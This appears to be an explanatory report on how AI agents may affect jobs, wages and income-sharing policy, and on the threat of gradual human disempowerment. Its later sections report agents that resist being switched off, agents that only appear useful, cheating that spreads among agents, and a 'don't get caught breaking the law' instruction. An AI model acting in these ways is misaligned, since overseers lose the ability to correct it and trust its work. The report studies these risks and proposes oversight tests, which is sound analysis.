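In the model, jobs could also disappear gradually or all at once. In one example, people and agents work in the same firms. As the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, these firms cut a few hours of work at a time, until the number of coders and writers has fallen from 4.6 to none. In another, people and agents work in separate firms. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. AI firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. Both examples assume that people can get 1, not 0.25, outside these firms.

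So a small improvement could matter more than many large ones before it. To gauge how close AI teams are to the threshold, Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord, who found in early experiments that a team's output grew with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At that rate, doubling the team gives about 1.4 to 1.6 times the output. The threshold is a power of 1, so AI teams are well below it by this measure. But the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using a team.

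Imas and colleagues argue that weak coordination helps explain why such capable models have changed the economy so little. The evidence fits their argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that firms take years to adopt new technology.

### Where might people still have work?

#### Checking what agents do

An agent may process a claim almost for free, but someone still has to check that it did so correctly. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes a working paper in which the economist Christian Catalini argues that the cost of automation is falling quickly, while the cost of human checking falls little because people need time to read and judge. Paid work would then move towards deciding what agents should do and taking responsibility for the result.

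Suppose an insurer pays 10 cents for an agent to decide a claim and $3 for a person to check the decision (six minutes at $30 an hour). If 2% of unchecked decisions are wrong and each mistake costs $200, checking prevents an average loss of $4 per claim, which is more than it costs. If a better model is wrong on only 1% of claims, the average loss falls to $2, and the insurer saves money by dropping the check. Checking can therefore employ many people while agents are cheap and unreliable, but fewer as agents improve.

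A firm may also drop checks that are worth making. If customers bear half the cost of each mistake, the insurer expects to lose only $2 per claim even when 2% are wrong, so it has no reason to spend $3 on a review. Catalini warns that firms in this position will use agents that do well on visible measures such as speed while hidden errors accumulate, which he calls a "hollow economy". If liability rules made the insurer pay for the whole loss, it would have a reason to keep the reviewer.

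Agents might take over the checking too. In the a16z crypto interview *AI just gave you superpowers*, Catalini said that anything people can measure will be automated. If an insurer has enough records of good and bad decisions, it can train an agent to tell them apart. People would still check the cases where nobody has written down what a good answer looks like, or where the checking agent is likely to repeat the first agent's mistakes.

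Fewer people may also learn to check AI's work, because reviewers usually gain their judgement by doing junior work, which is most at risk. Catalini suggests that beginners could practise with AI and gain years of experience in months, but firms would still need a reason to train them.

#### Work that people want a person to do

Customers may also pay more because a person is involved. Imas calls work of this kind the relational sector. It includes singers and baristas, and he thinks it could also include doctors who still give patients their diagnoses in person while agents handle insurance forms and calls to pharmacies.

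In the interview with Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people could spend real money on an art print. They valued a unique print much more if they believed a person, not an AI, had made it. When the researchers said that 500 copies existed, the value of the human print dropped sharply, while that of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks buyers had lost the sense of a connection with one artist. This suggests that artists can't simply mass-produce such work, which limits what one artist can earn but leaves room for many artists.

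An art print is very different from a medical diagnosis, however, and Imas says economists lack the data to know how many jobs have this quality. His idea also conflicts with Restrepo's view that patients would eventually prefer a sufficiently capable machine to a human therapist. If some patients would refuse a machine at any price, no amount of compute would fully replace human therapists.

Trammell accepts that such jobs may survive but doubts they will receive a large share of spending. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who expects machines to provide all the horses, yurts and yoghurt anyone could want. This economist might conclude that people will spend the rest of their money on singers. But people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. If agents keep inventing desirable products, everyone in the relational sector could also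 end up with a tiny share.

#### Work that the law reserves for people

A legislature could allow only humans to judge criminal cases, prescribe medicines or approve bridges. Agents could not then undercut them, so the price of compute would not limit their pay. Similar rules already bar unqualified people from many professions, so this would not require a new kind of law.

Reserving work for people by law would raise prices for customers. If an agent could read a scan for $1 but the law required a $100 consultation, some patients would go without. Others might use a service based in another country. Requiring a person to sign each decision also doesn't ensure that the person thinks about it. A doctor who approves 500 scans a day adds a salary to the cost but does very little for safety. The case for reserving work is therefore strongest where people have a reason to want a human to be responsible,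 as in a criminal trial, and weakest where the only aim is to preserve jobs.

### What has happened to employment so far?

By autumn 2026, the visible effects were small overall and concentrated among young workers. Imas and colleagues review studies that found little change in total earnings or hours, and one estimate that only 3–7% of the time workers saved with AI translated into higher pay. Much of this research predates the spread of agents. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that the employment rate for Americans of prime working age was at its highest since its peak in 2000.

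In the occupations most exposed to AI, however, estimates of the decline in junior employment range from 7.7% to 19%, mostly because firms hired fewer beginners. Starting pay fell by 4.2%. Senior workers kept their jobs and pay, and some gained. The 19% figure, from a Stanford study revised in August 2026, is how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs has fallen behind that of their peers. Such a gap can have other causes, since the industries that use AI most may be cutting back for unrelated reasons.

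Online freelancers lost work and earnings after chatbots appeared, and the jobs that remained were more complex. Start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar young firms. As Imas and colleagues claim, these findings fit their model, in which AI is good at separate tasks and poor at coordination. But they already knew the findings when they published the model, so the fit does not test its predictions.

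Imas expects AI to affect wages before it changes employment or the structure of markets. This might resemble what happened between 1920 and 1940, when American telephone companies gradually replaced their operators with machines. The operators mostly found other work, but at lower pay. A slow decline in pay like this barely appears in unemployment figures, and Imas worries that governments would respond to it less readily than to a sudden crisis.

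### How could people share the income?

If Restrepo is right, society would be richer, but most income would go to the owners of compute. Wages have long made up about 60% of income. The table compares an economy with that share to a hypothetical future economy in which total income has tripled and wages make up 10% of it.

| | Labour share of 60% | Labour share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
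| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Raised by a 30% tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Raised by a 10% tax on capital income | 4 | 27 |

A government that relied on taxing wages would lose half its revenue while the country became three times as rich. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for such a future on people's welfare, their democratic power, feasibility, and whether the policy would last if AI developed differently than expected. No way of sharing the income does well on all four.

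#### Taxes on capital

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed higher taxes on large capital gains, on companies' lasting returns from AI and on automated labour, as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports. Such taxes would apply to income that shifts from wages to capital, and governments already have offices that collect most of them.

The main objection to such taxes is that they discourage investment. *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026) cites research from the free-market Cato Institute linking higher corporate taxes with less research and fewer patents. The objection also applies in Restrepo's model, where growth comes from building more compute, so a tax that slowed construction would leave less to share. A tax on unusually high profits would deter less investment than one on every data centre, since investors would still earn a normal return.

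A tax on automated labour is difficult to design because agents are hard to count and ordinary software also replaces work. Taxing each agent would encourage firms to combine several into one. Taxing compute would be simpler, but a hospital that used compute for research and replaced no workers would also have to pay.

#### Transfers

A government could pay everyone the same universal income, or use a negative income tax, which pays the most to people who earn the least. For example, a negative income tax could guarantee $12,000 a year and reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone with no earnings would get $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 would get $7,000 on top of their earnings, and the payments would stop at earnings of $24,000.

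For 100 adults, half earning $10,000 a year and half well above $24,000, a negative income tax that guarantees $12,000 would pay each of the lower earners $7,000, for a total of $350,000 a year. A universal income of $12,000 would cost $1.2 million. The net costs differ by much less, because the government could recover most of the universal payment by taxing the same people. But a universal income reaches people without any check on their earnings, while a negative income tax requires up-to-date earnings records and lets recipients keep only half of each extra dollar they earn.

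A Google DeepMind paper that is also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 measures and recommends starting with a negative income tax. Payments under this tax rise automatically as wages fall, so the government need not predict how much work AI will replace. The recommendation rests on an evaluation by several AI agents, which is weaker evidence than a trial with people. If wages almost vanished, the negative income tax would effectively become a universal income.

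Transfers also need enough money to fund them. If a company replaces a $200,000 engineer with agents that cost $190,000, it saves only $10,000, far too little to make up for the lost salary. If the agents cost $20,000, it saves $180,000. Trammell thinks AI is unlikely to stay only slightly cheaper than people for long. Even with enough money, as Patel notes, a government can't easily tell who lost a job because of AI, and voters may object to paying a former engineer more than many people earn by working.

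#### Wider ownership

A country could give everyone a share of capital instead of taxing its owners each year. OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms and pay the returns to citizens. In the table's future economy, a fund that owned a fifth of all capital would receive 54, or 18% of national income, and its payments would grow with the economy.

OpenAI leaves open who would pay for the shares. If the government buys them with borrowed money or taxes, it must start buying long before the returns arrive. If companies hand them over, the effect on existing owners is much like a tax. Nicastro also argues that the government can't be trusted with more capital, because state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt. That figure mainly shows that governments promised more than they saved. It is a good reason for strict rules on what a fund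 may pay out, but it doesn't show that the fund would invest badly. Giving the shares to individuals would keep them out of politicians' hands, but people short of money might sell, and ownership could become concentrated again.

People could also own agents themselves. Ramesh Raskar of MIT compares today's AI to the age of mainframes, the large computers that only organisations could afford, and expects everyone to have personal agents as they now have personal computers. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* reports that his Project NANDA is meant to keep the network open before a few companies control it. An agent that acts only for its owner could get that person better deals, especially since people with weaker agents tend to pay more. But it is unlikely to provide a living, because if anyone can run a copy of the same agent, competition will reduce what it earns to roughly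 the cost of its compute. Lasting income would go to people who own something others can't copy, such as chips, land or a trusted brand.

#### Public compute

Since most income in his model goes to compute, Restrepo suggests treating it as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. A government could build data centres or take a stake in private ones, then rent out the capacity and pay citizens a dividend. It could also give each person an allowance of compute to use or sell. People would then have a share in the resource that limits their wages, and their allowance would be worth more if compute became more expensive.

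A dividend from public data centres would also expose the people who receive it to a single industry. The dividend could collapse if the price of compute fell or the government built the wrong kind of chips, whereas a fund with many investments would spread the risk. Public data centres may also be run less efficiently than private ones, and a government that controlled much of a country's compute could decide who used it.

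All these policies are harder for a country that rents its agents from abroad. It can tax what its own firms and residents earn, but much of the income from compute would go to owners in other countries. Its public fund could buy foreign shares if it had the money before they became expensive.

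## Could people lose influence even if the agents do as they are told?

A universal income, a public wealth fund and a dividend from public compute all depend on a government continuing to pay them. Voters can usually insist on such payments, partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If agents took over these tasks, governments and companies might respond less to what people wanted, even if people kept their votes. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend less on people. It could happen even if every agent followed its principal's instructions exactly.

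### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out six claims, which amount to this argument:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's labour, taxes, cooperation and attention.
2. AI could replace people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition rewards firms and states that replace people, and those that refuse fall behind.
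4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to make them do so.
5. A loss of influence in one part of society weakens people's defences in the others, until they can no longer recover it.

People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that an unplanned kind of influence may matter more. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work, so most firms have to make things that people want. Nobody has seen a modern economy without this link, so the link is easy to overlook, and it is hard to say how much influence people would keep without it.

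### A government that doesn't need its taxpayers

Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, mostly by taxing what people earn and spend. After agents take over most work, it raises €200 billion a year, mostly by taxing five equally large companies that run data centres. These figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | €100 billion | €200 billion |
| From what people earn and spend | €80 billion | €20 billion |
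| From the five companies | €5 billion | €150 billion |
| Loss if people earn and spend a tenth less | 8% of revenue | 1% of revenue |
| Loss if one of the five companies leaves | 1% of revenue | 15% of revenue |

Before the change, bad schools would eventually cost the government a lot of money. Afterwards they would cost it very little, and the finance minister would have more reason to worry about offending one company than about neglecting all the country's workers.

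Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible loss of influence to what happens in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But it still needs its people to staff its hospitals, schools and oil platforms, so it doesn't show what would happen to a state that hardly needed anyone.

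States have also needed soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links the growth of public education and political rights to the need for skilled workers and motivated troops. A government that relies on human forces must also avoid giving orders they might refuse. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general can decline to defend a hated president. Agents that always obeyed would remove this check on governments.

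People could lose influence even while elections continued. Agents might draft the bills, other agents might advise ministers on which to choose, and the laws might become too complex for anyone to follow without an agent's help.

The influence of pensioners is a reason to doubt that political power depends so heavily on economic usefulness. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet they are a powerful group in many democracies because they vote. However, their votes count because the result is upheld by officials, judges and police officers, who also expect to retire one day. The example shows that one group can keep its rights after it stops being economically useful, but not that people would keep their rights if almost nobody were useful.

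### Why not simply stop?

If a government required a person to approve every important decision, local firms might lose customers to foreign rivals that let agents decide in seconds. States face similar pressure from military rivals. People may also stop training for jobs they expect agents to take, which gives employers even more reason to use agents.

This competitive pressure is probably strongest between firms that sell the same product. A state with inefficient offices can survive for decades, and its citizens can decide that human judges are worth the extra cost. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues therefore also depends on fierce competition between states, which is less certain.

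People might also use one institution to correct another. If wages fall, the state can tax the five companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them. If the state protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain more power over what they hear. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares such replies to a shell game. Each sounds reasonable alone but relies on another institution that also depends less and less on people.

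The links between institutions can help people too. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence politics and public attitudes. But many governments later taxed tobacco heavily and banned its advertising, while they still needed healthy workers and voters.

#### Ideas that don't need people

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of them, which limits the harm it can do. If agents could keep it spreading, this limit would no longer apply. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point.

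Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example, a chatbot character that persisted partly because language models could easily reproduce it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The character did little damage, and people did most of the spreading.

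#### How bad could it get?

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state acts. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably meet their basic needs, perhaps because data centres outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Extinction is the most speculative of these outcomes, since people would have to lose both their income and every chance to reverse the change.

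### Does selection favour agents that protect themselves?

So far the agents have stayed the same while institutions changed around them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would change the agents as well. He points out that natural selection doesn't require genes. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, he gives three conditions:

- **Variation:** members of the population differ.
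- **Retention:** each generation resembles the one before.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

Populations of agents meet all three conditions to some extent. Firms give their agents different instructions, tools and limits, although many agents run on the same few models. A firm can copy an agent exactly, so successful traits persist. Firms also keep agents that make money and replace those that don't.

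One of Hendrycks's examples is a company that changes "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose 10 of every 100 sales agents have the looser instruction, earn slightly more, and therefore multiply 5% faster each month. After *t* months, the ratio of loose agents to strict ones is:

(10 / 90) × 1.05ᵗ

The loose agents catch up after about 45 months, though none has disobeyed an instruction. But if inspectors found and shut down 6% of the loose agents each month, the multiplier would fall to 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987, and these agents would slowly disappear. Selection can benefit the public as long as inspectors can tell the agents apart.

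Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. An agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. An agent that only appears useful may spread just as widely as one that is useful, because users can't always tell the difference, as in Anthropic's office market.

#### Wild or domesticated?

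Showing that selection will occur is easier than showing that it will favour selfishness. Dogs evolved through selection, but people did much of the selecting and favoured animals that got on with them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) cites a paper by Boudry whose title describes evolvable AI as "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat. Hammond and colleagues note that the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on an objective the developer has chosen. Competition with other agents could add to this pressure.

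Developers can still select for the wrong thing by accident. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately met Lewontin's conditions. Each run began with 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions using slightly different versions of the same prompt. The market rewarded either accuracy or low token use, and new agents replaced any that went bankrupt. The agents developed undesirable traits that neither market directly rewarded. This supports Hendrycks's claim that nobody has to design such traits, although the researchers built the market to make evolution possible.

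In Baum and Durdanovic's artificial economy, strict property rules kept agents from getting rich without solving puzzles. A lot therefore depends on who sets the rules and whether they can enforce them.

Behaviour can also spread among existing agents, as cheating did among DeepMind's mathematical agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that selection can act on such cultural habits as well as on the agents themselves. An inspector who checks agents only before their release would miss habits that spread afterwards.

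### Would people's own agents protect them?

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would own the agents and could direct them through property and votes. Their agents could also make them better citizens. Suppose a law lets people appeal to a human when a bank refuses them a loan. The law is worth €10 a year to each of ten million people and costs the banks €40 million a year. The public gains more than the banks lose, but the banks have good reason to lobby against the law, and no one will spend a week defending €10.

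An agent could read the bill for a few cents, contact other users' agents and collect €1 from each person who wants to keep the law. If everyone joined, they would have €10 million for a campaign. People could also ask their agents where a policy was likely to lead while they could still change it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully.

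But the banks would have agents too, and organisations may run most of the capable ones. Loyal agents can also leave a shared problem unsolved. Suppose a woman who values the right of appeal tells her agent to get the best return on her savings, and it invests in banks that lobby against the law. The agent has done what she asked, and moving her savings elsewhere would cost her money without noticeably helping the law. Millions of savers could be in the same position.

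AI can change what people produce even when it leaves them in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete against teams of people and AI before they compete directly against autonomous agents. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, competition will still favour them. The paper also warns against treating all deference to AI as a loss of power, since taking good advice can be sensible.

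#### The lesson of the aristocracy

Ownership may not protect people's influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Owning land did not give the aristocracy control of the new sources of wealth.

Matthew Barnett drew a different lesson from the decline of the aristocracy in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper. Few people regret that decline, so he asked why a peaceful decline in human power should be bad from an impartial point of view. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks losing relative power is always a disaster. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants kept the same rights as everyone else. The comparison is weaker for AI agents because people might not keep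 such rights, and the agents' own interests might not matter morally.

### Slow change and resistance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI adoption is slow and that institutions adapt. The small overall effect of AI on employment so far fits this view. But gradual disempowerment is also slow, so what matters is whether institutions can adapt faster than agents spread. Institutions can take a long time to adapt, as when the European Union took 39 years to replace its product liability rules.

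Society can also influence how the technology develops. Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI research focuses too much on replacing workers, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. They want more research on agents that work well with people, and report that a small but growing number of businesses are moving toward such agents after disappointing attempts at full automation.

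If teams of people and agents outperform agents working alone, competing firms will keep people. This answers the claim about competition, but the answer is weaker if agents eventually do better without people. Hendrycks expects they will, and remarks that a jury may judge better than one expert, but not if it consists of adults and toddlers.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes the problem worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

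Jedlička also expects results to differ from place to place. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, while China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. Early decisions can have lasting effects, as Britain's 1846 choice of a railway gauge did. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment therefore seems less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

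These are good reasons to reject any claim that people will inevitably lose influence, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they are most useful before agents can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. And a country that kept people in charge might face economic or military pressure from one that did not.

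### The case for a mixed society

Although much of this discussion treats people and agents as rivals, Bratton and colleagues imagine a society in which the two think and work together, and want people to learn to govern such a network and live within it. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the older picture of one vast machine mind is almost certainly wrong. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group on a similar idea, symbiogenesis, in which organisms combine to form new kinds of life. The group considered it as an alternative to thinking of AI as either a master or a tool.

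If people and AI agents needed each other, that would answer the worry about power, because institutions would still have a reason to serve people. But living together doesn't guarantee that this need will last or that both sides will have a say. For example, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria. They have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years, but have lost most of their genes and can't live alone.

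*Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the essay by Bratton and colleagues, reports two of the essay's claims that bear on power. The first is that how well someone performs a role does not depend directly on whether they are a person, an AI or a group. The second is that a network's intelligence will lie more in its rules, procedures and precedents than in any one agent.

If that is right, people will keep a role only while they do it better or more cheaply than agents, or while a rule reserves it for them, and power will belong to whoever can change the rules. In a planning office with five officials and forty agents, for example, the officials might rewrite the agents' procedures every month after hearing from residents, or they might sign whatever the agents propose. People and agents work together in both cases, but residents have real influence only in the first.

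Neely would require a named person to answer for the whole system, not just for one model within it. This would give residents someone to blame when things go wrong, but they would still need a way to remove that person or change the rules.

### How could anyone tell?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority, and notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They also ask how to distinguish AI that makes people more capable from AI that displaces them.

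None of these figures is enough to answer that question on its own. If officials approve 99% of what agents recommend, the recommendations may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped reading them. To find out, an auditor could plant 100 serious errors among the recommendations. Officials who caught 90 would clearly be exercising judgement, while officials who caught only five would be contributing little to the decisions.

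The table covers several safeguards and measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose. They set no thresholds, so the tests and signs of failure are examples.

| Safeguard or measure | A possible test | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of critical decisions | Plant errors and count how many officials catch | Officials approve most of the errors |
| Limits on what AI systems may own or spend | Add up the assets and spending that no person supervises | The total keeps growing despite the limits |
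| Taxes on income from AI | See whether voters can block a cut in their payments | People receive money but can't defend their right to it |
| Laws and decisions that people can understand | Ask residents to explain and challenge a decision without an agent | Only agents can find the rule that applied |
| AI delegates | Compare a delegate's choices with those its user makes after studying the issue | The choices drift apart, or the user can't overrule the delegate |
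| Effective democracy | Follow cases where most voters and the largest AI companies disagree | Voters win elections but almost never change the policy |
| Human influence on culture | Track how ideas that people originate reach a wide audience | An idea spreads only if agents choose to promote it |

Several of these safeguards cost money, which gives firms a reason to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps and to need international agreement. They also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because AI could shape what voters want. They believe people can still intervene, but write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

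*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong and effective influence. A low value amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. The scale does not show how influence is divided, so the average could be high even in a society where a few owners decide everything. Using the scale also requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

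An institution could test its ability to recover by practising work without its agents. A tax office, for example, might have its staff handle appeals on their own for one week a year. If it had cut its assessors from 300 to ten and none of the ten could still work out a tax bill, it would fail the test, even though the law still allowed the minister to switch the agents off.
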